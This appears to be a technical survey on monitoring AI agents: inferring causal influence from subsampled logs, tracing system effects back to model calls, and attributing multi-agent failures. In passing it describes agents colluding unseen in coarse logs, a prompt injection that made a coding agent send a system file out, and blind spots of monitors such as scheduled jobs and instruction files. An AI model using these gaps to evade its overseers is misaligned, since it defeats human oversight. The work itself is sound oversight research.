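The overseer needs to know how many steps the agent took between checkpoints, rather than how many minutes passed. Storing a running step count in every checkpoint would be enough. Without those counts, it is much harder to estimate P, the matrix of one-step transition probabilities. *Estimating the transition matrix of a Markov chain observed at random times* (2014) recovers P by assuming that many one-step moves are impossible, but its condition for a unique answer fails if every state can last more than one step, as files and permissions usually do.

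Random timing also makes regular activity easier to detect. If an agent opens a permission at ten past every hour and closes it at twenty past, snapshots taken on the hour will never show it open. Twenty-four snapshots at independent random times would have about a 99 percent chance of showing it open at least once. The overseer would then know the permission had been open, but still need a record of the agent's steps to find out what it did with the permission.

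## Recovering the fine-grained causes from a coarse record

Suppose the purchasing department has two agents, one that negotiates with suppliers and one that sets budgets. After every step, the overseer scores how willing each agent is to spend, but keeps only every second pair of scores. In this record, each agent's score helps predict its own next score but not the other agent's. The only arrows in the measured graph run from each agent to itself.

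The obvious explanation is that the agents ignore each other. But the record would look the same if each agent responded only to the other. An influence would then cross over at one step and come back at the next, and the overseer would see only where it ended up. In the vector autoregression, the two possibilities are:

```
ignore each other      respond only to each other

A = [ a  0 ]           A = [ 0  a ]
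    [ 0  a ]               [ a  0 ]
```

In both cases, A² has a² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and if each agent's noise has variance 1, the noise in the record has variance 1 + a² for each agent and no covariance between them. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so if the noise is Gaussian, we can't tell the two explanations apart even with unlimited data. Unequal noise seldom helps; with a = 0.5, for example, both explanations can fit unless one agent's noise variance in the record is more than four times the other's.

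An overseer looking for collusion would want to know which of the two possibilities is true. A recovery method has to report both or make an assumption that rules one out.

### Listing every graph that fits

Hyttinen and colleagues apply the path rules in reverse to find which true graphs could have produced the measured graph. The analyst estimates the measured graph with ordinary statistical tests, then gives it to a general-purpose constraint solver together with k, or a range of values for k. The solver traces the paths through each possible true graph to work out the measured graph it would produce, and returns every true graph for which the result matches the estimate. The method doesn't give the strengths of the influences, but it also assumes nothing about their form.

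For the two agents at k = 2, the solver would return both explanations. For the page, note and message, assuming each variable also influences its own next value, the result depends on k. At k = 2, only the correct graph, X → Y → Z, fits the measured graph, out of 512 possible graphs on three variables. A direct arrow from page to message would make the page a common cause of the next page and the next message, which would add X ↔ Z to the measured graph, where it is absent. At k = 3, X ↔ Z appears with or without the direct arrow, so two graphs fit. They differ only in that arrow, so the overseer would not know whether guarding the notes is enough to control the messages.

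Success at k = 2 depends on detecting that one two-headed arrow is missing, and the tests are less reliable for two-headed arrows than for one-way arrows.

Hyttinen and colleagues prove that deciding whether any true graph fits a given set of one-way arrows is NP-complete for every fixed k of 2 or more. A graph can be written as a table of zeros and ones, and raising that table to the power k gives the graph's paths of length k. Recovering the graph therefore means finding a k-th root of such a table, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Many cases are still manageable. With k = 2 and a tenth of the possible arrows present, the solver handled graphs of 65 variables within an hour, stopping after 1,000 solutions. An earlier specialised program reached 35 variables, a size the solver solved in a few seconds.

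Those tests started from measured graphs without errors. When analysts estimate the graph from a real record, a few wrong arrows often mean that no true graph fits it. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore added a version that weights each estimated arrow, and each missing one, by its reliability. The solver then looks for the true graph whose measured graph has the lowest total weight of disagreements with the estimate. It solved seven-variable problems in a few seconds with weights from Bayesian tests, but took tens of minutes with equal weights. With 1,000 entries, it could handle up to 12 variables, though slowly. For an overseer who starts from a log, 12 variables is a more realistic limit than 65.

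### When k is unknown

An overseer who inherits a log may not know k, the number of steps between entries. *Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning* (Plis, Danks and colleagues, 2015) presented three algorithms that find every candidate for the true graph that could explain the record at some value of k. The search is finite in most systems, because the measured graph stops changing once k is large enough. It was still extremely slow, taking nearly 1,000 minutes on one graph of only six variables.

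*Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, Calhoun and colleagues, 2022) cut this to six seconds. Its program, sRASL (also called GRACE-C), uses the same kind of constraint solver but adds constraints from the large-scale structure of the graph. It divides the variables into groups whose members all influence one another, directly or indirectly. Influence between any two groups can only go one way, since otherwise they would be a single group, which rules out many candidates early.

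The benefit depends on the size of the groups. With 98 variables in 14 groups of seven, sRASL found all the solutions in about 20 minutes. With 32 variables in a single group and k = 4, it finished none of the graphs within 24 hours. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of groups, but at least exponentially with their size. The solver itself seemed to reach its limit at about 100 variables.

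A single agent working in a loop will probably form one group, because almost everything it does can influence its later prompts. A chain of agents that pass work in one direction would suit the method better. The overseer can also add known facts about the design, for instance that one agent always receives another's output. Abavisani and colleagues found that fixing even two arrows in advance made the search faster.

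For the page, note and message at k = 2, the correct measured graph fits only one true graph and one value of k, so the overseer would recover both. From k = 3 onwards, the measured graph is the same at every k, so the overseer would learn neither k nor whether the page affects the message directly.

To test how sRASL handles errors, Abavisani and colleagues changed one arrow in each measured graph and had the program find the closest match. It often recovered the true graph, except at high k. It did better when it also listed every graph equivalent to the closest match, but the researchers scored it by whichever listed graph was nearest to the truth. An overseer would have to choose from the list without knowing the true graph. A more recent program, *RnR* (2025), addresses the same problem with a focus on brain imaging.

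### Using the shape of the noise

An overseer can't tell from the graph methods whether the two agents are responding to each other. To find out, the overseer needs more information from the record than which arrows are present, and non-Gaussian noise can provide it.

Suppose the negotiating agent's noise is +1 or −1 at random, while the budget agent's noise can take any value in a range. If the agents ignore each other, the unpredictable part of the negotiator's recorded score is its current noise plus *a* times its previous noise, and this sum can take only four values. If they respond to each other, the budget agent's previous noise replaces the negotiator's previous noise in the sum, which can then take any value in a range. A histogram of the unpredictable part would therefore distinguish the two cases.

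Gong and colleagues build a general result on this idea, their Theorem 2. The procedure behind it has four stages:

1. Regress each entry on the one before, which gives A^k.
2. Subtract the predictions. What remains is a mixture of the noise from the last k steps.
3. Separate the mixture into its sources with independent component analysis, a technique that works only if the sources are non-Gaussian. This also shows in what proportions each source reaches each series.
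4. Match the sources by the shape of their distributions. Noise from the same series has the same shape at every step, and its effects weaken as it gets older. The effects of noise from one step ago are the entries of A.

The theorem assumes that k is known, that disturbances die out, that there are no hidden common causes and that the noise of each series has a different shape. Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine A except for some signs, so the overseer might know that a variable has certain effects but not whether they are positive or negative. The data also determine the signs if every variable has a positive influence on its own next value, or if every noise distribution is asymmetric.

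The theorem is too broad as stated, however, and the two agents show why. Let each P(m) below be a separate random count from a Poisson distribution with mean m, with the mean subtracted:

```
                             negotiator's noise    budget agent's noise

ignore each other            P(2)                  P(1) + a P(1)
respond only to each other   P(2) + a P(1)         P(1)
```

In each row, the two agents' noise has different shapes, as the theorem requires. Yet both rows give the negotiator's recorded score the noise P(2) + a P(2), and the budget agent's the noise P(1) + a P(2) + a² P(1), so the records are statistically identical. The proof relies on a result about separating sources that does not apply when two sources reach the recorded series in the same proportions. Here, every source reaches only one agent's score, so the proportions don't help tell the sources apart. This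 gap in the proof should matter less for agents that influence both themselves and each other. For a pair like this one, differing noise shapes will often settle the question, but aren't guaranteed to.

In Gong and colleagues' simulations with two series, k = 2, only 100 entries and noise that was mostly small but occasionally large, the method estimated A with a mean squared error of about 0.0007. A version that assumed Gaussian noise had an error of 0.013, partly because it could settle on any of several equally good solutions. Two standard techniques that fill in the missing steps by interpolation had errors of 0.088 and 0.39, both worse than setting every influence to zero. An overseer should therefore not interpolate a log and analyse the result as if it were complete.

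Gong and colleagues can also estimate k by fitting the model with several values and checking which best predicts data held back from the fit. This identified the correct value, 2 or 3, in all 50 simulated records. The results were less clear for real hourly temperatures from a house. For the effect of the outdoor temperature on the living room, the best value was k = 4, or steps of 15 minutes. For its effect on the kitchen boiler's temperature, the fit kept improving up to k = 5, the largest value they tried, which suggests a continuous process with no smallest step.

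### Series recorded at different rates

An overseer may have a log entry for every message but a snapshot of the notes file only every few steps. Tank and colleagues extend the theory to such records, where each series has its own k. They also allow the noise in different series to be correlated, which Gong and colleagues did not.

Recording series at different rates can determine some of the missing signs. If the record sometimes contains one series at one step and another at the next, it determines the first's influence on the second, including its sign. For two series that start together, the condition is the same as for uneven gaps between snapshots, so recording one every 2 steps and the other every 3 works, but recording them every 2 and every 4 does not.

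Rates of 2 and 3 would also show whether the two agents respond to each other, even with Gaussian noise. At some point the record would contain the negotiator's score at one step and the budget agent's at the next. These scores are correlated if the agents respond to each other and uncorrelated otherwise.

Treating the faster log as complete can leave the overseer with a wrong answer or no unique one. Tank and colleagues illustrate this with the note-and-message numbers from earlier, where the influence disappears at k = 2. If the record contains every second message and every fourth note, but an analyst assumes it contains every message and every second note, an analysis of variances and covariances has no unique answer. If the record contains every sixth note instead, and the analyst assumes every third, the analysis has a unique answer, but it is wrong in the same way as for a record of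 every second step.

In simulations with two series, the estimates were stable when disturbances faded slowly. They became unreliable once the largest eigenvalue of A, roughly the share of a disturbance that survives each step, fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. At k = 3, an eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves an eighth of a disturbance by the next entry. Accuracy declined more gradually when one of the two series was complete.

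Computing time is a more serious obstacle. For the exact algorithm, it grows as 2^((k+1)p), where p is the number of series. That means 256 combinations for two series at k = 3, but more than eight billion for three series, such as pages, notes and messages, at k = 10. Tank and colleagues could not run simulations in reasonable time when both series were incomplete and had different rates, so they had no practical way to test their theorem for rates of 2 and 3, although it covers that case. They also had to restart the algorithm 1,000 times on each simulated record to avoid poor solutions.

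### Using later entries as stand-ins for missing ones

Linear equations describe many agents poorly. In *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid them by relying on the fact that a missing value often affects the next recorded one. If a note persists, for example, the next recorded note contains information about the one the record missed, so it can serve as a *proxy*, an imperfect substitute for the missing value.

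The method first estimates the measured graph. It then treats A → B as a possible direct influence only if the measured graph has both the one-way arrow A → B and the two-headed arrow A ↔ B. At k = 2, this rules out a direct arrow from page to message, since X ↔ Z is absent. At k = 3, both arrows are present, so the method must test whether the unrecorded steps in between can explain the whole connection.

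To see how the test works, suppose the page affects the message only through a missing note m. Then:

```
P(message | page)    = sum over m of  P(message | m)    × P(m | page)
P(later note | page) = sum over m of  P(later note | m) × P(m | page)
```

Nobody can observe P(m | page), but both lines are linear in it. So if the later note carries enough information about the missing note, the first line must be a linear function of the second. Both left-hand sides can be estimated from the record. The linear relation generally fails if the page also affects the message directly. The same method handles the missing page, which is another possible go-between. In principle, checking whether the relation holds answers the question that the constraint solver left open at k = 3.

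Liu and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, unlimited data determine the causal graph, without the strengths of its links. Every variable must influence its own next value, because otherwise there would be no proxies. A small change in a cause must produce only a small change in the probabilities of its effect. This condition could fail for an agent that holds an order as soon as a price rise passes 20 percent. The proof also relies on the usual assumptions of one-step memory, unchanging behaviour and no hidden common causes. The overseer does not need to know k, because the procedure still works without the one stage that uses it.

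The first condition rules out, before any data is analyzed, the case where the two agents respond only to each other, because neither then influences its own next value. In that case, the method's output would be that the agents ignore each other. If they were in fact colluding, this would be wrong, and nothing in the output would show the error.

In simulations with five variables, k from 2 to 5 and 600 to 1,200 entries, the method was more accurate overall than all four rivals, although its accuracy fell somewhat at larger k. Many of the simulated influences were nonlinear. The two rivals that ignored subsampling slightly outperformed the two that allowed for it, one of which was the method of Gong and colleagues, so correcting for missing steps with the wrong model can be less accurate than not correcting for them.

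Liu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 558 people, each scanned twice, six months apart. The method traced the spread of Alzheimer's disease outwards from the hippocampus and nearby regions, in line with clinical studies. It did this using many very short records instead of one long one, so it may also work for an overseer who has hundreds of short runs of the same agent.

### How well agent logs fit

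All these methods assume the same causes operate throughout the record. But an agent's behaviour changes when its developer updates the model or the instructions, and it may change between planning a task and carrying it out. The overseer can split the record at these points, but each part then has fewer entries.

They also assume one-step memory and a k that is constant, either overall or within each series. Agent logs often break both assumptions. For less regular records, *ITSY* (2026) addresses causal discovery from irregularly timed series, and *P-stationary structural equation modeling* (2026) addresses identifying causal effects when observations are incomplete in time.

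None of the methods can correct for hidden common causes, such as an unlogged instruction to both agents. Hyttinen and colleagues left this problem for future work.

The methods based on linear equations can't be used on logs that record tool names instead of numbers. The constraint solvers can still work, because they need only a measured graph, but the tests that produce this graph tend to miss arrows in categorical data.

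Gaps in a record can stop a standard tool from running. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, tested eight methods of causal discovery for time series, and six could not accept missing values. The other two reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.61 when a fifth of the values were missing at random, and 0.62 and 0.50 when the gaps removed the highest values of each variable. An agent's log might have gaps like these if the logging software fails when the agent is busiest. The better method's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned its settings using the true graphs of their simulated systems. The gaps they tested were also irregular, unlike those in a subsampled record.

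Records of computer systems are a harder test than simulations, and they resemble agent logs more closely than brain scans do. *Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series* (Aït-Bachir, Assaad and colleagues, 2023) tested ten methods on seven datasets, from sources including message queues, a web server and antivirus software, and compared the results with graphs drawn by experts or derived from the design of the system. The highest F1 score was 0.45, and many scores were zero. PCMCI+, a widely used method, scored 0.40 on one recording of a messaging system and zero on another recording of the same system. Each recording lasted about five or six minutes, with an entry every second.

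Data preparation also affected the scores. Some of the series had misaligned timestamps, and aligning them differently raised one method's score on the antivirus data from 0.30 to 0.45. Aït-Bachir and colleagues think the results were poor mostly because the methods' assumptions were broken, as systems move between normal and critical states, influences are not linear, and some causes act faster than the monitoring software records. They also mention hidden common causes as a possible reason.

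None of the ten methods corrects for missing steps, so the study does not show that the recovery methods would do as badly as these ten. But correcting for missing steps would not solve the problems of changing states or hidden causes, and an overseer should expect much lower accuracy on real logs than in the simulations.

### Causal discovery on an agent's own log

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied causal discovery to agents. They built a calculator from three language-model agents: a manager, an agent that breaks expressions into parts, and an agent with tools for arithmetic. They ran it 290 times on 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 and recorded the time of every tool call. They then used one program to map which calls usually followed which, and another to infer from the timing which calls depended on which.

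The maps showed that the calculator agent sometimes used the tool for evaluating parentheses, even though the sum had none. The model had added some of its own. The maps also showed that in most runs the manager did arithmetic itself, although its job was to delegate. The researchers gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, which reduced the problem but did not end it. After they also tightened the written instructions, only the calculator agent used the tools.

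They calculated how many runs an overseer would need to draw such conclusions. In 122 of the 290 runs, the process reached a point where a division was followed by an addition from either the calculator agent or the manager. Estimating how often each branch occurs to within five percentage points would take 157 such runs. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a branch that occurs one time in a hundred, an overseer would need 298 such runs, which would mean running the whole system about 418 more times.

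This is useful for debugging, but it is weak evidence that causal discovery works on agents. Counting the manager's calls is enough to show that it is using tools, without a causal graph. The best causal evidence came from changing the instructions and running the system again. Fournier and colleagues did not compare the inferred dependencies with a known graph, and they acknowledge that the approach still needs testing on real applications. They also had every tool call, so the study does not test recovery from a coarse record. They could easily have tested this by deleting every second call from the 290 logs and checking which dependencies remained.

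### Choosing a method

All the methods in this table assume stable behaviour, one-step memory, no hidden common causes, and a k that is constant either overall or within each series.

| What the overseer knows | Method | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable measured graph, and k or a small range for it | Constraint solver | Every true graph that fits, without strengths |
| A reliable measured graph, but not k | sRASL | Every true graph that fits at some k |
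| Numerical scores for two or three variables, with roughly linear influences and non-Gaussian noise; k is known or small enough to estimate | Estimation from the shape of the noise | One table of influences, possibly with some signs undecided |
| The same, but with a known k for each series and some series recorded more often than others | Estimation from mixed rates | One table of influences, with more of the signs settled |
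| Numerical scores for variables that persist from step to step, with smooth influences of any form; k is optional | Proxy variables | One graph, without strengths |
| Unlogged instructions probably affected several variables, or k varied widely throughout | None of these | No reliable graph; the overseer needs a finer record or an experiment |

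## Tracing an effect back to the model call behind it

A causal graph shows what generally influences an agent, but an overseer investigating an incident needs to explain a single event. Suppose a script on the purchasing department's server cancels an order at 15:00, and the department wants to know which model call, if any, led to it. The server's log records the script and the time, but shows model calls only as encrypted network traffic. The agent's log contains the model calls, but may not include what its scripts did later.

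The overseer can try to match the two logs afterwards, or monitoring software can attach an identifier to each model call as it happens and copy the identifier to whatever follows from the call.

### Matching the logs afterwards

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that matches an agent's effects to the model calls behind them. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system whenever a chosen event occurs. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model while the encryption library holds them as plain text. Another records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. Developers do not have to change the agent.

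AgentSight links system events to model replies using three clues:

- **Process ancestry.** Every Linux process has a parent, so an overseer can follow a program back through the script that started it to the agent.
- **Closeness in time.** An event may belong to a reply if it happens just afterwards. The window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** A file name, web address or command from the reply turns up again in the system event.

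Process ancestry shows that an event came from the agent, but not from which model call, because the agent's process usually spans many calls. Timing narrows this down, though less well when several agents work at once. Suppose six agents run inside one program, and each receives a reply every five seconds, at unrelated times. When one of them causes an event, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the others received a reply in the half second before it. A 100-millisecond window reduces that to about 10 percent but misses slower actions. Matching the text of the replies to the event can settle some of these cases, but not when the reply contained a script that generates its file names as it runs.

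In one test, hidden instructions in a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, so k is about 14 for someone who reads only the merged trace. A second language model read the merged trace and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In another test, with six coding agents on one project, the trace showed agents delaying each other by locking shared files.

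The monitor slowed three programming tasks by 0.4 to 4.9 percent (2.9 percent on average), with three runs per condition. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships". This is too strong, because their evaluation consists of these timings and three case studies, and they did not count how many links were wrong.

### When timing points to the wrong cause

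Suppose the script that cancelled the order at 15:00 was a job the agent had scheduled at 14:00. The delay is 7,200 times as long as AgentSight's longest window. Widening the window to an hour would not help much, because an agent that calls the model every five seconds would make 720 calls in that time, and any of them could have led to the cancellation. Tracing the script's ancestry would fail too, because the operating system's scheduler starts the job, so the script does not descend from the agent. AgentSight keeps events only from the agent and its descendants, so it would not record the cancellation.

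Files can carry influence between sessions in the same way. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions when they start. If an agent adds a line to that file on Monday and a new session acts on it on Thursday, the two sessions share no process, and no reasonable time window covers both.

Timing can mislead even over a few minutes. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an investigation of a malicious download on a computer whose browser had made 225 network connections. An investigator who chose the connection closest in time to when the file was saved would have blamed Google. The browser saves files in the background, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the save. An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent that runs tools in the background.

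### Passing a label along

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, avoid guessing by labelling events as they happen. Their monitor also uses eBPF to read the traffic between agent and model. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the process that sent it a numbered label, which then spreads by fixed rules:

- A new process takes its parent's label.
- A file takes the label of the process that writes to it.
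- A process takes the label of a file that it opens or runs.
- A network connection takes the label of the sender and passes it to the receiving process.

For the cancelled order, the record might look like this:

```
14:00:05  agent sends a prompt to the model        agent        label 41
14:00:09  agent writes a script                    script file  label 41
14:00:10  agent adds the script to the schedule    schedule     label 41
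15:00:00  scheduler reads schedule, runs script    new process  label 41
15:00:02  script contacts the ordering system      connection   label 41
```

The overseer looks up label 41 and finds the prompt. This works however long the delay was, and it would still work if all timestamps were rounded to the nearest hour. An explicit identifier can therefore replace fine timing for this purpose. The overseer still needs the order of the entries, but a counter can record that.

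Labels can spread too far. Under the four rules alone, the scheduler in this example would take label 41 when it read the schedule, and could then pass it to every other job it started. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. It also does not let an older label replace a newer one, or a label from one session replace a label from another. It records these blocked transfers so that the connection remains visible. Users can add expiry times and lists of files to ignore.

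Bao and colleagues measured the slowdown from both monitors on one machine, averaging five runs for each task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label passing | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's cost therefore comes from passing labels, especially in compilation, which involves many system calls and few model calls.

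In the first of two case studies, a harmful scheduled job ran after the agent had finished, and AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the job to the conversation that had set it up. In the second, an instruction that one session left in a file changed what a later session did, and 126 log entries connected the two sessions. Each case involved five interactions with the model. In the first case, all five belonged to what Bao and colleagues call a single session chain, so an overseer might still have to read several exchanges to find the one that set up the job.

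Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not have made either connection. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They report the labels' overhead but acknowledge that the rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified", so an overseer does not know how often the labels are right.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat more evidence for a similar system. In its scripted scenario, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program then read. The researchers tested two versions of the monitor on two kinds of computer, 30 times each, and all 120 runs reproduced the expected chain. These runs show that the rules work reliably on a chain planned in advance, but not how many false links would appear on a busy machine. In a separate stress test, the slowdown was 0.2 to 3.5 percent.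 Agent-Warden's mark is also less specific than AgentLoupe's label, because it shows only that something is connected to the agent, without identifying a prompt.

Many developer tools use identifiers inside the agent's software. Wang and colleagues describe tools built on OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard, that link model and tool calls to their workflow. Ordinary files do not automatically carry these identifiers. When Cui and colleagues ran Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, on the same scenario, it recorded the agent's part, but the trace stopped at the file.

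### Dependency explosion

Suppose a program runs all day, alternately reading a request and sending a reply, and each reply depends only on the request just before it. After 20 requests and 20 replies, there are 20 real links. If the log treats the whole program as one unit, however, any reply might depend on any earlier request. The first reply has one possible cause, the second has two, and the twentieth has 20:

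```
1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 20 = 20 × 21 / 2 = 210
```

So 190 of the 210 possible links are false. Security researchers call this *dependency explosion*, and it gets worse the longer a program runs. With 100 requests and replies, only 100 of the 5,050 possible links are real.

Precise times help less than one might expect:

| What the log contains | Possible links | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
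| All requests and replies, without their order | 400 | 5% |
| The same, in exact order | 210 | 9.5% |
| The same, with the number of the request that each reply answers | 20 | 100% |

Knowing the order of events rules out causes that came after the effect, slightly less than half of the possibilities. More precise timestamps can't rule out more, because the figure of 210 is already based on a perfect clock. A request number removes the remaining false links without needing a clock.

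False links also multiply when an investigator traces an event through several programs. Each wrong link can lead to another long-running program with many inputs of its own.

### Splitting a program into units

Lee and colleagues address this by dividing a running program into *units*, each of which handles one request, email or web page. They examined 94 long-running Linux programs and found that all of them work in loops, generally handling one input per pass. Their system, BEEP, finds these loops without the program's source code. It uses a few training runs to identify the loops that handle input or output, then modifies the program to log the start of each pass. It also logs when one unit passes work to another through memory, as when a browser tab sends a background process a request to save a file.

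In the staged download, an ordinary system log produced a graph with 354 links. BEEP's graph had 23 and showed both the malicious page and the email that had led the user there. Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day of normal computer use. BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average, and more than ten times smaller for 74 of the files. The modified programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower, and their logs were about 12 percent larger on average.

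BEEP can miss a handoff that never occurred in training, which would remove a real link. If it overlooks a loop, it merges several units and brings back some of the false links. Someone must also prepare each program in advance, which may be impractical for a company that uses hundreds of them.

An AI agent also works in a loop, but its earlier steps stay in its prompt, so its model calls can't be treated as mostly independent units like those of a web server. If the agent reads 20 pages in one conversation and writes a note after each, any page could have influenced every note written after it, which gives 210 possible links. Splitting the log by model call would mislead an overseer who then assumed that each note depended only on the latest page.

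A task that starts with an empty prompt is a safer unit for an agent. Twenty such tasks would have 20 links if they share no files or stored memory. AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label for a similar reason. Developers can therefore make their agents easier to investigate by giving each job its own conversation.

### Shrinking a log without changing its links

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses*, found that detailed system logging on an average desktop computer produced more than a million events a day. They reject sampling as a way to save space because it introduces random errors about which events caused which, and one false link can lead to hundreds more a few steps away.

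One method of shrinking logs merges events only when doing so cannot change the result of a trace. For example, if a program reads the same file twice, the two reads can become one entry if, between them, nothing wrote to the file and the program wrote nothing. In a month of logs from 31 machines, this reduced the data by 56 percent on average. A looser version, which also merges bursts of activity by a single program, reduced it by 70 percent.

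Xu and colleagues then picked 20,000 events at random and traced their causes in the full and reduced logs. They also tried merging similar events within ten seconds of each other, regardless of what happened in between. The table shows how many traces gained false links:

| Method | Traces with false links |
|---|---|
| Exact merging | 0 |
| Exact merging plus bursts | 45 (0.2%) |
| Merging within ten seconds | 2,778 (13.9%) |

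Merging by time also saved less space, increasing storage capacity 1.85 times compared with 2.18 times for exact merging. The programs tested were ordinary office and server software, not AI agents, but the result directly measures how batching records by time damages attribution.

*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to merge more events by considering the whole graph. Suppose a program alternately reads file A and writes file B. Xu and colleagues' exact rule cannot merge these events, because a write falls between any two consecutive reads and a read between any two consecutive writes. If A has not changed, though, the later reads bring in nothing new, so Hossain and colleagues merge all the reads into one entry and all the writes into another.

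Hossain and colleagues also remove most timestamps from the links by splitting programs and files into versions. Suppose a program reads page 1, saves a file and then reads page 2. The file can depend on page 1 but not on page 2. The reduced graph has one version of the program from before it read page 2 and another from after, and it connects the file only to the earlier version. This preserves the timing needed to trace causes. Creating a new version at every input would give about 26 versions of each program or file, but they avoid unnecessary versions and need only about 1.3.

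Hossain and colleagues prove that tracing backwards from any event in their reduced log gives the same sources as in the full log. Tracing forwards also gives the same results if the trace starts when a program or file has just acquired a new source, which is when it could have been compromised. On five sets of logs, their method kept one event in seven on average. A more aggressive version, which preserves only links from original sources such as network connections, kept about one in nine. Their reimplementation of Xu and colleagues' method kept more than half. When Hossain and colleagues also used a more compact file format, their logs took up 35 to 41 times less disk space.

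A log reduced to one event in seven is as sparse as a record with k = 7, but it can be used to answer the same questions about sources as the full log, because software processed every event before choosing which to discard. An overseer with limited recording capacity can therefore lose less information by monitoring everything briefly and storing a reduced version than by monitoring only every seventh event.

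The guarantee covers every link in the original log, including false ones. If a long-running program produced 190 false links, a reduced log that preserves every trace will preserve those too. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of trace named in the proof. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to measure how much less useful a log becomes to an investigator after reduction, and compares several methods by how much they shrink a log and how much of its value as evidence they keep.

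### The limits of identifiers

A label shows only that an influence could have reached an event. A program may, for example, open a labelled file and ignore its contents. Agent-Warden deliberately marks a parent process when a marked child exits, even if the parent never uses the child's output. This makes it less likely to lose a link that runs through a short-lived program, but it also creates more false links.

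Agent-Warden's labels can also disappear, because it keeps its file marks in memory, where they do not survive a restart and may be lost when memory runs short. It cannot detect when programs exchange data through shared memory or use some of Linux's faster ways of reading and writing files. If the agent emails a colleague who then cancels the order by hand, no label on the server will connect the email to the cancellation. No one can add labels to a record after the fact, so an overseer who inherits an unlabelled log has to use ancestry, timing and text instead.

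A correct label identifies the model call behind an effect, but if the prompt contained the user's request, three web pages and an old note, the label does not show which of them mattered. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents whose records link a model call to the tool calls, system operations and effects that followed. The paper explicitly does not claim that the content of any particular input caused the action. The system also checks each chain for missing records, so an overseer can tell whether it is complete.

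Comparing the text of the inputs with the text of the action helps only sometimes. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a model may summarise or translate what it read, leaving no matching words. A page can also change which tool the agent uses even if none of the page's content appears in the tool call. Labels on the inputs can instead cause false alarms. A rule that flags every run in which the agent reads a web page and then writes a report will also flag harmless research.

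Their system, NeuroTaint, first checks whether the source and the action are similar in meaning. If they aren't, it removes or changes the source and assesses whether the agent would still have acted the same way. This is a simple form of the tests that can show which of several linked steps was decisive. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, against 0.522 for a system based on labels and known tool paths. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is meant to detect, so NeuroTaint's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. It also needs the full log of prompts, tool calls and stored memories, which a coarse record would not contain.

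## Finding the decisive step and testing it by rerunning

Labels can connect a cancelled order to the model call behind it, but dozens of steps may have led to that call, and any of them could contain the mistake. Researchers call the search for that mistake *failure attribution*. A person or program examines the log of a failed run and names the *decisive step* and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it.

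### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose the purchasing department divides its work among four agents and, as a result of the run below, holds an order it should have placed:

```
step 1  reader   opens the price list
step 2  writer   notes "Part 40 up 30 percent" (the rise was 3 percent)
step 3  checker  approves the note without noticing the error
step 4  sender   tells purchasing to hold the order
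```

The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, a definition that comes from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a thought experiment in which the action at step t is corrected and the rest of the run unfolds from there. The decisive step is the smallest t for which the run then succeeds. Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would have saved the order, so the decisive step is 2 and the writer is responsible.

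*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TraceElephant, that uses a different definition: the decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. The writer's error did not make failure inevitable, because the checker could still have caught it. By this definition, the decisive step is step 3 and the checker is responsible.

Formally, failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation fails. On a strict reading, that happens only at step 4, because the sender could have reread the price list before then. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by considering each agent's role. The checker's job was to catch errors, so they treat the chance of recovery as lost when the checker missed this one.

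The first definition locates the origin of the error, and the second locates the safeguard that should have stopped it. Two attribution tools using different definitions can therefore identify different agents as responsible for the same failure, and both be correct.

Sometimes no step meets the usual definition. If an agent emails confidential prices to a competitor and later deletes the order file, correcting either mistake alone still leaves a failed run. Under the definition in TraceElephant, the email is decisive because the agent could not undo it afterwards. The word "correction" is also vague. The reader made no mistake at step 1, but it could have added a warning that the rise was only 3 percent, and that might have saved the order too. Someone therefore has to decide which steps contained errors before applying the definition.

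### How often models find the decisive step

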